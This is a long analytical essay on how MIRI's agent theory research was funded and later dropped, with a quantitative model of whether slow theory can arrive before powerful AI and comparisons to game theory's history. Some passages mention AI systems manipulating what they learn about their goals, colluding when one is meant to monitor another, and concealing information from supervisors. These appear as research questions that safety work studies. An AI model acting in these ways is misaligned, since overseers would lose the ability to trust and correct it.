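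*Inductive Coherence* gave a way to assign probabilities that respect logical relations, so that the probabilities of two mutually exclusive statements never add up to more than 1. The companion paper's method learned patterns, such as how often each digit appears in π. The simplest ways of getting these two properties seemed to conflict, and logical induction came out of attempts to get both. If Soares is right, most of the reviewers judged the two parts without having seen the combined result.

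Open Philanthropy judged the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive" overall. Its staff compared the combined output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor, and its advisers thought a supervised student would have done much more. The advisers generally did not think solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for safety, although some thought it could help.

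They agreed most strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, that is, by 2036. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, is how companies build today's leading AI systems.

Before the review, MIRI predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much longer conversations, whether or not it had made real progress. If MIRI was right, the review was weak evidence about the quality of its research. But researchers doing poor work could make the same excuse, and Open Philanthropy could not see a better way to judge the research.

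### Why Open Philanthropy paid anyway

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but decided against it because of its doubts about agent theory. It thought it could make a case for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and in September 2016 it announced a grant of $500,000. This was a large sum for MIRI, which by its own account raised $589,248 from 251 donors in its fundraiser later that year.

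Open Philanthropy explained that its staff were unsure of their own assessment, partly because MIRI had worked on the risks of advanced AI for years when hardly anyone else did. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI's work. If he was right, a grant could be very valuable, since traditional funders were unlikely to support such unusual research.

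Most of the other reasons for the grant would have applied even if the theory produced nothing useful. MIRI attracted technical people to AI safety, usually without drawing them away from places where they might do more good. It was unusually pessimistic, and Open Philanthropy thought it useful for some researchers to concentrate on how standard approaches could fail. MIRI had been one of the first organisations to explain the alignment problem in detail, and the advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that it deserved some support for that. Part of the grant compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

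Open Philanthropy also had reservations unrelated to mathematics. It thought MIRI's often undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of alignment or afraid of being associated with it. It also worried that MIRI's staff had very little hands-on experience with machine learning. It said there was a strong chance it would renew the grant after a year, but that it would look more closely after two. By then it would probably want a stronger and more easily evaluated case for agent theory, good results from a newer machine-learning programme, or some other clear benefit.

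### Larger grants from 2017 to 2020

Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI sooner than expected. In October 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

The main change was one very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and generally regarded as outstanding in the field. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with those qualifications as excited about MIRI's work. It also worried less about appearing to endorse MIRI, because it had by then made several other AI safety grants.

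After the review, most of its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical that agent theory would succeed. But it now thought there was a much better case that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", especially since it was so different from other AI safety work. This reasoning can justify funding a theory that will probably fail, as long as success would be valuable enough. However, it depends heavily on the size of that chance, which Open Philanthropy did not estimate in numbers, and one enthusiastic expert is limited evidence for it.

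The next grant decision relied less on a written argument about the research. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* described the pros and cons as much the same as before. An advisory committee for such grants set the amount by combining its members' judgements. Open Philanthropy made a still larger grant in 2020.

| Grant | Amount | Period | Main influence on the amount |
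|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year, with renewal likely | Strong doubts about the research, balanced against MIRI's other contributions |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | A favourable review of logical induction |
| 2019 | $2,652,500, including money added that November | Two years | A committee's combined judgement |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Not stated in the 2019 record, which lists it | Not stated in the 2019 record |

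The four grants total about $14.6 million, but all of it was general support that MIRI could spend as it liked, not money specifically for agent theory. MIRI (2017) told donors that it was starting new lines of research while continuing its agent theory. The new work soon became its largest focus, and MIRI kept most of it private. Open Philanthropy increased its support largely because of logical induction, while MIRI was moving most of its effort to this other work.

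### What MIRI said had failed

In December 2020, MIRI announced in *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the work it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". The work was meant to find a practical way to build AI that people could align. Its researchers had hoped to avoid gradient descent, the standard method of training a neural network by adjusting its numbers in many small steps. MIRI was judging this work rather than agent theory, and later described the projects as engineering-heavy.

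Soares, who wrote the verdict, meant that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the project to make it their main work. He did not know whether the problem was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. Part of the reason was speed, since he thought alignment researchers were working to a deadline and that a project moving too slowly should make way for one with a real chance of influencing the first very powerful systems.

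In the same update, MIRI chose two pieces of agent theory as its most interesting public work of the year. The first was Scott Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames. The usual model of an agent assumes a fixed boundary between the agent and its environment, with fixed channels for observing and acting. Garrabrant began instead with a set of possible worlds. A frame is a table with a row for each thing the agent might do and a column for each thing the environment might do, and each cell contains the resulting world. The same set of worlds can have several frames. For example, one frame might treat a whole company as the agent, and another only one of its managers. This lets a theorist ask when one agent is part of another.

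The second was infra-Bayesianism, developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel. An ordinary Bayesian reasoner starts with a list of complete hypotheses about the world and shifts its confidence towards those that predict well. This can go badly wrong if the truth is not on the list, which is likely for an agent smaller than its world. Kosoy and Appel allow hypotheses that only partly describe the world, and their agent chooses the action with the best guaranteed result.

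Suppose such an agent knows only that a coin lands heads at least 60% of the time. A ticket that pays one dollar on heads is worth at least 60 cents on average, so the agent would buy it for 50 cents. It would pay nothing for a ticket on tails, because the coin might always land heads. Like von Neumann's players, the agent chooses the best guaranteed result, but it is guarding against its own ignorance rather than another player.

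For the next two years MIRI kept its agent theory team the same size. It had scaled back its main alignment research, and its leaders were looking for a better plan.

### The end of the agent foundations team

MIRI decided in 2023 to put policy and public communication first. In 2024, it announced in its newsletter that the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, increasingly doubted that its research would produce significant results in the time available, because AI was improving so quickly.

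MIRI called some of the team's work "stellar" and said the team had made a real attempt at one of humanity's most important problems. It did not say that the theory was wrong. It had considered changing the team's focus, or making it an independent group that would use MIRI's charitable status and raise its own money, but decided a clean separation made more sense. The separation was not due to a lack of money, since MIRI (2024) expected to end the year with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years.

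MIRI's leaders had concluded that alignment research in general, including their own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". They now thought the best hope was an international agreement to halt work on the most advanced AI. So the decision rested as much on a forecast about AI and a judgement about politics as on the quality of agent theory.

Some people inside and outside MIRI disagreed. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, had recorded her dissent when MIRI announced its new priorities. She thought research was MIRI's strength in the medium to long term, and that it could use its experience of agent theory to develop frameworks for safety standards. She also expected stronger technical arguments to persuade regulators and AI companies more effectively than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

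A commenter on the same announcement argued that MIRI was giving up on new ideas too early. The commenter estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever developed an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same background assumptions. In the late nineteenth century, a shared belief in absolute rest kept physicists looking for the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light. Einstein made fast progress once he dropped that belief.

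This is a good reason to fund people with different assumptions, but it doesn't show that a breakthrough is likely. People remember scientific problems that were solved suddenly better than those that stayed unsolved.

Supporters also objected when the team left, asking who would do the research that the pause MIRI wanted in AI development was meant to make time for. Someone from MIRI replied that it still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. Its leaders thought it was good on balance that agent theory existed, but did not have enough hope in it to keep paying for it themselves.

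Another supporter had written an open letter against the decision, arguing that AI systems might soon be able to speed up this research if people kept it going. After talking to the team, the supporter did not publish it. The researchers would probably be better off raising their own money and setting their own agenda than staying in an organisation that did not believe in their work. The supporter had spent several weeks helping them look for a legal home, but they had not yet agreed on a leadership structure or a shared agenda.

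Abram Demski, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Garrabrant, described his search for funding as an independent researcher in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024). More than a month after losing his job, he had applied for grants without securing any, and had set up a page on Patreon, where people pay creators monthly. His highest tier was $50 a month. A reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at that level to earn a salary, and someone soon signed up for a new $500 tier.

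Demski planned to continue working on agent theory. His main question was when an agent that can rewrite itself will keep certain properties, especially those that make it safe. He saw this as a question about trust, because the agent must decide whether to rely on a successor that may be more intelligent and whose behaviour it can't predict in detail. Fallenstein and Kumar had worked on a version of the same problem that used formal proofs.

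Demski also wanted to work more openly. MIRI had kept much of its research secret in case it helped people build dangerous AI, and he thought this had slowed the work significantly, because secret research gets less feedback. He had never clearly understood how a secret discovery would eventually improve the world. This criticism applies more to MIRI's private work than to its published theory, but it suggests that MIRI was partly responsible for Open Philanthropy's difficulty in judging the research.

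### Who pays now

MIRI has more money than ever, but spends most of it on work other than agent theory. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported about $1.8 million from some 350 donors, plus $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had supported MIRI since at least 2020. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune also pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, then gave $10 million, and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. MIRI (2025) described two teams, one for communications and one for governance, working towards an international halt to the race for superintelligence.

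Agent theorists who work alone or in small groups have less secure support. They can apply to small funds and to regrantors, people who distribute money on behalf of larger donors. One of Demski's readers suggested Manifund, a website that would let American taxpayers deduct their donations to him. ALTER (2024), an Israeli non-profit, reported that work on infra-Bayesianism was continuing and that ALTER was preparing to move the work outside the organisation. It was hopeful about a new funding stream from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that pays for ambitious research.

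The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, offers a larger opportunity through its Alignment Project. Its call for work in economic theory and game theory relies heavily on the mathematics that Nash, Harsanyi and Selten developed. UK AISI wants to know, for example, what a strategic AI would reveal to its supervisors and how to give it an incentive to be honest.

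UK AISI also asks how to make rules for an AI whose abilities people don't fully know. Economists have a partial answer for human workers. An employer who doesn't know everything a worker could do can protect itself by paying a fixed share of the output, because the worker then earns more only when the employer does. Gabriel Carroll proved in 2015 that such contracts are optimal in this situation, assuming that no available action could badly harm the employer. A powerful AI might be able to do such harm, so UK AISI asks for the best arrangement without that assumption.

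In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that studies cooperation between AI systems, opened a funding call worth up to $10 million. The foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) also lists Google.org, Google's charitable arm, as a supporter. The call concerns interactions among large numbers of AI agents with different owners. It covers realistic test environments, the behaviour of agent networks, identity and reputation systems, and ways to monitor agents already in use.

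Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* sets more specific conditions than MIRI's old grants did. It offers up to $300,000 for exploratory projects and up to $1 million for more ambitious ones, and the whole fund would cover about ten of the largest grants. Projects last one or two years. Applicants need clear milestones and an argument that commercial incentives will not lead companies to solve the problem. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropic organisation that runs the application process, usually pays one year at a time and bases the next year's funding partly on progress. Independent researchers can apply but need a non-profit to manage the award. Applications closed in August, and decisions are due in autumn 2026.

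Some agent theory would fit these calls well, especially work on how agents cooperate or reason about each other. A general theory of what an agent is would fit less well, since it might have no useful milestone within two years.

### What outsiders have taken up

Outside interest is clearest in open-source game theory, the study of games between players who can read one another's source code. It offers a different solution to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two programs each search for a proof that the other will cooperate, and each cooperates only if it finds one. Each program's choice depends on the other's, so it may seem that neither could start.

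Löb's theorem, a result in logic, solves the problem. If a logical system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs will cooperate". If a proof of it exists, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the proof therefore exists, and they cooperate. A program that always defects can't exploit them, because there is no proof that it will cooperate. The two programs don't have to be copies of each other.

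This argument does not account for the limited time a real program has to search. Andrew Critch extended Löb's theorem to limited searches, and Soares cited the work in 2016 as showing that realistic, non-identical programs could cooperate without being exploitable. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced Critch's paper about a year late.

UK AISI's call now includes the open problems that Critch and several colleagues listed in 2022, and cites later research, including a 2025 paper by Sauerberg and Oesterheld. The call also covers how well AI systems need to understand one another to be able to cooperate, and how to stop them colluding when one is supposed to monitor the other.

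In the call, UK AISI also suggests that Selten's first refinement, which rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out, may be too narrow for AI systems that can commit themselves. A firm can't credibly threaten a ruinous price war, but an AI that shows its code to its rival might be able to make such a threat believable. Agent theory has given game theorists a new problem here, although a question in a funding call is still far from practical use.

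Agent theorists have also worked with researchers at AI companies. Jan Leike, who later worked at Google DeepMind and helped lead an alignment team at OpenAI, wrote a 2016 paper with MIRI's Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein on an old problem in game theory. Players can learn to predict each other only if each starts by giving some probability to what the other will actually do. This is difficult when each player is modeling an opponent at least as complicated as itself. Soares reported that the researchers had found a large class of strategies that meet the condition.

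In 2020 Stuart Armstrong of the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who was also a MIRI research associate, worked with Leike and two others at DeepMind on a related safety problem. They showed how an AI that learns its goal while acting can manipulate what it learns, and found conditions that prevent this. In both projects, researchers at leading companies took questions of this kind seriously, but they were working with people connected to MIRI, so this is weaker evidence than independent use would be.

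Logical induction has attracted interest among theorists; the 2024 paper on betting is an example. Progress towards practical tools has been slower. With support from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, Kumar led a follow-on project to his paper with Fallenstein. The project aimed to encourage developers of proof-checking software to make tools for systems that change themselves. Soares reported in 2016 that it was going slowly because HOL needed further development first.

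## Can a funder with a deadline wait decades for a theory?

If powerful AI is about ten years away, a theory that develops as slowly as game theory did will probably arrive too late. Game theory took 20 to 50 years to come into wide use, depending on the start and end dates chosen, and studies of other fields often find that basic research takes 20 years or more to affect industry. In a simple model, a theory this slow has about a one in twenty chance of meeting a ten-year deadline. The chance is much higher if powerful AI arrives later, or if AI systems speed up work on the theory. But AI seems likely to speed up proofs the most, and most of the time game theory took was not spent on proofs.

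### How long game theory took

The payoff lag is the time between a theory's first statement and its first large practical use. Neither date is obvious for game theory. Harsanyi (1994), in his Nobel *Banquet speech*, called the subject exactly 50 years old, counting from von Neumann and Morgenstern's book. The economist Faruk Gul finds the first use of game theory much earlier, in Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 analysis of competition between two firms. Cournot worked out how much each firm would produce given the other's output, and his answer is what economists now call a Nash equilibrium.

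The end date is just as uncertain. Economists took up the theory in the 1970s or 1980s, depending on the account. The first spectrum auctions took place in July 1994, and the Nobel committee announced its prize that October. The table gives the lag in years for each combination of start and end dates.

| Start of the clock | To wide use in economics (1970–89) | To the first spectrum auctions and the Nobel Prize (1994) |
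|---|---|---|
| Cournot's two firms, 1838 | 132–151 | 156 |
| Von Neumann's minimax theorem, 1928 | 42–61 | 66 |
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's book, 1944 | 26–45 | 50 |
| Nash's equilibrium, 1950 | 20–39 | 44 |
| Harsanyi's incomplete information, 1967 | 3–22 | 27 |

The 1994 prize is the weakest end point, because recognition usually comes well after use. The Economist's *From the archives* (2015) reprints the magazine's report on the award, which described game theory as already part of almost every economist's tool-kit. Better end points are the auctions, for a funder who wants a working tool, and wide use in economics, for one who wants researchers to think differently.

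Harsanyi needed Nash's equilibrium to solve his problem in 1967, so a funder who paid only for that last step would have depended on work that others had paid for 17 years earlier. Counting from 1967 therefore understates how long the theory took.

The lag between publication and use varied considerably. Biologists were using game theory 23 years after Nash's paper. Hospitals adopted Roth's redesigned matching system 36 years after Gale and Shapley's paper, but they had used a similar system since before that paper appeared. The Air Force's lag can't be measured this way, because it never got the science of warfare it had paid for.

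MIRI made agent theory its main work in 2013. If that year corresponds to 1950, when Nash's paper appeared, the theory would come into wide use between 2033 and 2052 and have its equivalent of the spectrum auctions in 2057. If 2013 corresponds to 1928, those dates would be 22 years later. No one can say which comparison is right, because Nash's paper became an obvious starting point only after economists had built on it.

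### How long other research takes

Game theory may just have been slow. In the 1960s, two US government agencies tried to measure how long research takes to lead to a product, and each reached a different answer that suited it.

*Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), a study by the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, covered 20 weapon systems and major pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles. Teams of specialists compared each system with its predecessor and traced the new technology back to the ideas it came from. They identified 710 "events", each a new idea together with the work that tested it. Basic research meant to solve a specific assigned problem reached a weapon system about nine years after someone had the idea. Basic research meant only to extend knowledge sometimes took 20 years or more.

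Project Hindsight counted only work done after the Second World War, so its results could hardly show the longest lags. Its teams also had only about three months to study each system. The final report warned readers not to draw conclusions about the value of science as a whole, and argued that people looking for a better amplifier would have been unlikely to invent the transistor without knowing quantum physics.

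The National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES, responded to Hindsight's early findings. Its researchers traced five civilian innovations back as far as they could: magnetic ferrites (materials used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (a laboratory technique for studying unstable molecules). Their history of ferrites runs from crystal chemistry in 1895 to the first commercial use in computers in the early 1950s.

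About 70% of the events in TRACES were research without a practical aim. About 30% of this research was complete 30 years before the innovation, 70% 20 years before and 85% ten years before, so the typical piece was finished 20 to 30 years before the innovation. Research with a practical aim came later, and only 38% of it was complete 20 years before the innovation.

Each agency had an interest in its result. The Pentagon wanted to manage research efficiently, and the National Science Foundation pays for research without a practical aim. The researchers also classified events differently, so part of the disagreement is about labels. Still, both studies found that research with no particular use in mind can take 20 years or more to reach users, while research aimed at a definite problem reaches them sooner.

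Agent theory doesn't fit neatly into either category. Its funders have a definite purpose, but no engineers are waiting to use the results. Hindsight's investigators thought scientists needed contact with engineers as well as a practical purpose. They found that scientists' results were most likely to be used when the scientists knew which engineers needed them and the engineers knew who was working on the problem.

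Another method is to look for the effect of research on a whole economy. Adams (1990), in *Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth*, built measures of accumulated academic science and compared them with productivity in manufacturing industries. Academic research took roughly 20 years to affect productivity in an industry that absorbed it directly. The lag was about ten years for academic technology and about 30 for science that reached an industry through other industries. These figures are averages across whole fields, so they are a weak guide to any single theory. *Research Lags Revisited*, a paper on American agriculture, argues that many researchers underestimate such delays, and adds that research keeps affecting production for a long time once the effects begin.

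*The Dual Frontier* (Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, 2017) used citations to link 4.8 million American patents to 32 million research articles. About 80% of articles that had been cited at least once led eventually to a patent, and 61% of patents led back to an article. The connection usually took two to four steps, for example from a patent to an applied paper and then to a more basic one. This suggests that basic theory usually reaches inventors through other researchers, though a chain of citations doesn't prove that the invention depended on the first paper. The study's main measure counts steps rather than years, so it can't show how long a funder should expect to wait.

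### How often neglected work is recognised late

A supporter of agent theory could accept all this and argue that the best ideas are sometimes the slowest to gain recognition. Researchers who study citations call a paper a "Sleeping Beauty" if it is ignored for years and then suddenly becomes popular.

In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) searched for sleeping beauties among 22 million papers from more than a century. They drew a straight line from each paper's citations in its year of publication to its citations in its best year, then scored the paper by adding up how far it fell below the line each year. For example, take a paper with no citations until the fourth year after publication, when it gets eight. The line passes through two, four and six in the years between, so the paper scores 2 + 4 + 6 = 12. A paper that did get two,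 four and six scores zero. They also divided each year's shortfall by that year's citations, if there were any, so early attention lowers the score.

The highest-scoring papers had been cited little for most of a century. Citations of Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis began to rise sharply in 2002. Ke and colleagues found no sharp boundary between such papers and ordinary ones, and many papers became influential more than 50 years after publication. About 80% of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers received at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines. Game theory also owed much of its later success to another discipline, although it was never as obscure as most of these papers.

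Late recognition is nevertheless rare among neglected work. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (van Raan and Winnink, 2019) covers medical papers published between 1980 and 2007 that averaged no more than one citation a year in their first five years. Of these, 5,247 averaged at least five a year in the next five years and about 4.3 million did not, so the chance of later recognition was around one in a thousand. For papers published around 2000, doubling the period of neglect cut that chance by a factor of about eight.

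These odds are too low for a theory that experts already take seriously, since most little-cited papers probably deserve their obscurity. But they are too high as odds of practical use, which is much harder to achieve than a citation. The figures still count against treating neglect as a promising sign, so a funder who backs a theory because no one else does needs some other reason to think it is good.

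Van Raan and Winnink also found that inventors were increasingly citing these papers in patents before other scientists noticed them. Practitioners may therefore start using a theory while academics are still ignoring it, which would shorten the lag that matters to a funder.

### A race between a theory and a deadline

A funder worried about AI needs to know how likely the theory is to become useful before the deadline, the point after which it can no longer influence how people build the first very powerful AI systems. Nobody knows when that will be or how long the theory will take, but a simple model can show how the two uncertainties interact.

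Suppose the theory takes at least *L* years to pay off, plus a random wait that averages *M* years. The deadline is also random, and is on average *D* years away. For both the extra wait and the wait until the deadline, the chance that the wait ends in the next year stays the same however long it has lasted.

The theory wins only if two things happen. The deadline must not arrive during the first *L* years, which has probability exp(−*L*/*D*). After that, the theory and the deadline are in a straight race. In each short period, the theory has a chance of arriving proportional to 1/*M* and the deadline has one proportional to 1/*D*, so the theory arrives first with probability *D*/(*D* + *M*). The chance of success is therefore

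exp(−*L*/*D*) × *D*/(*D* + *M*).

The history of game theory suggests a minimum delay *L* of about 20 years, the shortest time from Nash's paper to wide use in economics, and an average further delay *M* of about 20 years. The average total is then 40 years, close to the 44 years from Nash's paper to the auctions. The chance that a theory is useful before the deadline is exp(−2) × 10/30, or about 4.5%, if the deadline is on average ten years away, and about 31% if it is on average 30 years away.

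Backing more theories protects a funder against a bad theory but not against an early deadline. With *D* = 10, the chance that the deadline comes after year 20 is only 13.5%. If every theory needs 20 years, the chance that at least one succeeds before the deadline cannot exceed 13.5%, however many grants the funder makes.

The model leaves out a good deal:

- The theory may never pay off. If there is only a 10% chance that it ever would, the 4.5% becomes 0.45%.
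- A half-finished theory may help. Altair's hope, for example, is partly that researchers will recognise a dangerous agent when they see one, and a rough definition might be enough for that.
- The clock may have started already. If it started in 2013, only seven of the first 20 years remain, and the chance rises to about 17% for *D* = 10 and 48% for *D* = 30.
- Money can shorten the wait, especially in a field with few researchers, and the model treats the wait as fixed.
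- The deadline and the wait may be linked, because the same AI systems that bring the deadline closer may speed up the theory.

The last omission is the most serious. If AI shortens the lag fivefold, so that *L* and *M* are both 4, then with *D* = 10 the chance rises from 4.5% to about 48%. But only the ratios between the three numbers matter, so if AI also brings the deadline five times closer, the chance stays at 4.5%.

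| Average time to the deadline | Theory at game theory's pace | Twice as fast | Five times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Under 0.01% | 0.1% | 4.5% |
| 10 years | 4.5% | 18% | 48% |
| 30 years | 31% | 54% | 77% |

### What forecasts of AI imply

Forecasts of advanced AI cover the whole range in the table. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), at the fast end, is a detailed scenario in which AI systems overtake the best human AI researchers during 2027. Someone who expects that should use a *D* of about 2, which gives a theory with a lag like game theory's no realistic chance of succeeding in time.

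*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a much slower forecast from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The researchers' combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that machines working unaided would outperform people at every task. In the model, the deadline has an even chance of arriving within about 0.7 × *D* years, so a median of 2047 means a *D* of about 30 for someone starting now. The model also fits the survey reasonably well, since a median 24 years after the survey implies an 11% chance in the first four years, close to the 10% the researchers gave.

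The survey's estimates also depended heavily on wording. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, the date for a 50% chance moved from 2047 to 2116, though the two questions sound nearly the same. The survey is also dated, since AI has improved quickly since 2023. Open Philanthropy's advisers considered a shorter horizon in 2016. They judged agent theory especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI by 2036, and the model supports that judgement for a theory that starts from scratch.

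Governments or companies could also postpone the deadline. MIRI is working for an international halt, and in October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

Suppose a halt lasts exactly ten years, and the deadline comes an average of ten years after the halt ends. The deadline could then arrive during only ten of the 20 years before the theory can pay off, so the chance of success rises from 4.5% to exp(−1) × 10/30, or about 12%. If AI assistance also made work on the theory five times faster, the chance would be about 94%. But a halt that kept AI at its present level might also prevent much of that assistance, so supporters of agent theory can't simply add the benefits of a pause to the benefits of better AI.

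### Whether theory matters most when there is more time

One reply to the deadline is that a funder should focus on the cases in which the theory could make a difference. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a donor explains a $25,000 gift to the programme, which brings researchers from fields outside computer science into AI safety. The donor thought that some of the basic research PIBBSS supports had a low chance of success but might be critical if artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, takes longer to arrive than expected.

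Suppose a funder thinks *D* is equally likely to be 10 or 30. In the model, the overall chance of success is then about 18%, and 87% of that chance comes from the case where *D* is 30. This funder should judge the theory mainly by how useful it would be in the slower world, even though the faster world is just as likely.

Most successes happen in the slow world, but they may not need a grant today, because other people have more time there to do the same work later. A grant brings the payoff forward. Doing so by one year raises the chance of success by about half a percentage point if *D* is 10 and by about one point if *D* is 30. The slower world is still better for the funder, but by a factor of two rather than seven.

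Many researchers hope that moderately capable AI systems will soon do much of the alignment research themselves. The donor also thought basic research might matter most if that plan fails, or if AI abilities increase very suddenly. This is a good reason to have an alternative, but it is hard to reconcile with the hope that AI will shorten the lag. If AI systems can't be trusted to do alignment research, they may not be much help with agent theory either, and the chance of success falls back towards 4.5%.

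### Whether AI can shorten the lag

AI systems have become much better at mathematics. In 2024 a Google DeepMind system reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, but needed up to three days for some problems. A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems within the students' time limit, enough for gold. In 2025 DeepMind's AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best known method derived from Volker Strassen's 1969 work.

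Progress on whole research projects was less clear at that point. The Japanese company Sakana AI reported in 2025 that one of three papers written by its AI system had scored well enough in peer review to be accepted at a machine-learning workshop. Workshops have lower standards than the main conferences, and the company had selected the three papers from a larger set. Systems have improved a good deal since then, so these results are better read as a minimum for what AI can do now.

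Formal theory should benefit early from AI, because a computer can check a proof. An AI system can try thousands of approaches to a theorem and keep the one that works, without anyone having to judge the failures. AlphaEvolve relied on the same advantage, since a program could score each of its attempts. Much of agent theory consists of theorems that a computer can check. Kumar's slow project to improve proof-checking software for self-modifying systems looks like work that AI could speed up a great deal.

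Proving theorems caused little of game theory's delay, since Nash needed little more than a year for his main result. The delay came from questions that no proof-checker could have answered, such as how to describe players who don't know each other's aims, and from the time economists then needed to learn the theory and find uses for it. An AI that could prove any theorem on request in 1950 would probably have brought the spectrum auctions forward by only a few years.

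Suppose in the model that half of both *L* and *M* is formal work, which AI makes five times faster, and the other half is choosing concepts and finding uses, which AI doesn't speed up. Then *L* and *M* fall from 20 to 12, and with *D* = 10 the chance of success is about 14% instead of 48%. Even if AI made the formal half instant, the chance would reach only 18%.

AI might speed up the other half too. Part of game theory's delay was the time it took people to learn difficult mathematics, and an AI system that has read the whole literature doesn't need a textbook like Luce and Raiffa's. It could also test a proposed definition of an agent against hundreds of examples in an afternoon. But it may lack a reliable way to tell whether a definition is the right one, and people lack this too.

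Some people who responded to the PIBBSS donor had thought about this difficulty. Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS and had recently stepped down as its leader, was enthusiastic about theory but thought that theory alone is a poor guide to what to work on next or whether the work is making progress. She had seen many attractive ideas lead nowhere because nothing forced the researchers to make them testable. If she is right, faster proofs would mostly produce more such ideas. She proposed looking for ways to use theories to predict how real systems behave, without giving up on theories that can't yet be used this way.

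Adam Scholl, another commenter, doubted that the history of science supports quick tests. He found it hard to imagine Charles Darwin, Sadi Carnot (founder of the theory of heat engines) or Claude Shannon (founder of information theory) saying that their work depended on immediate feedback from the systems of their day. Lucas Teixeira, PIBBSS's research director, replied that he would be surprised if Carnot and Shannon had not benefited from contemporary industrial advances. Both could be right, since Carnot's theory was very general but he had working steam engines to think about. Game theory also developed alongside real markets and arms talks. Agent theorists now have AI systems to study that did not exist when MIRI took up the subject, though Altair would say these are the wrong kind of system.

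The remaining reply is that theory done now could guide automated researchers later. AI systems can work on a well-posed problem much faster than people, but someone has to pose it. One of MIRI's supporters made a similar argument against closing its agent theory team. On this view, researchers should work now on good definitions and open problems that AI systems can take up later.

The kind of work the funder pays for matters a great deal here. Suppose AI will soon make all theoretical work five times faster. A year of human work today then saves only about ten weeks of later work, and with *D* = 10 it adds about one percentage point to the chance of success. If AI won't speed up the kind of work the funder supports, a year of it today still saves a full year, and that year adds more to the chance of success because the other work is faster. In the example where formal work becomes instant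 and the rest takes as long as ever, bringing the payoff forward by a year adds about two points.

Proving another theorem in an established framework is therefore the easiest work to postpone. Working out what the theorems should be about is harder to postpone, but Open Philanthropy found that work the most difficult to judge.

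## Does an early failed prediction count against a theory?

An early failed prediction is weak evidence against a theory, because the fault may lie in the experiment or in the assumptions that connect the theory to it. Game theory failed one of its first laboratory tests in 1950, and Nash equilibrium is still a poor guide to how people will play an unfamiliar game. Game theory became a standard tool anyway. Its concepts helped economists design rules, and attempts to explain the early failure led to new predictions, some of which were right. Agent theorists have made few testable predictions, though researchers can now test some of the theorists' claims about capable AI systems, with mixed results.

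### The first experiments

In January 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of RAND ran a deliberately hard test of Nash equilibrium. They chose a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players earn less at the equilibrium than they would by cooperating, and had the economist Armen Alchian and John Williams, the head of RAND's mathematics department, play it 100 times. The players could communicate only through their moves.

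The payoffs, in pennies, favoured Williams. The table lists them with the number of rounds that ended each way.

| Alchian | Williams | Alchian's payoff | Williams's payoff | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | ½ | 1 | 60 |
| Cooperates | Defects | −1 | 2 | 8 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 1 | −1 | 18 |
| Defects | Defects | 0 | ½ | 14 |

In equilibrium both players defect in every round, which would have earned Alchian nothing and Williams 50 cents. Full cooperation would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth 1993) reports that they earned 40 and 65 cents. Flood and Dresher concluded that people don't generally choose equilibrium strategies. Later experimenters have repeatedly found the same pattern, with play far from equilibrium but well short of full cooperation.

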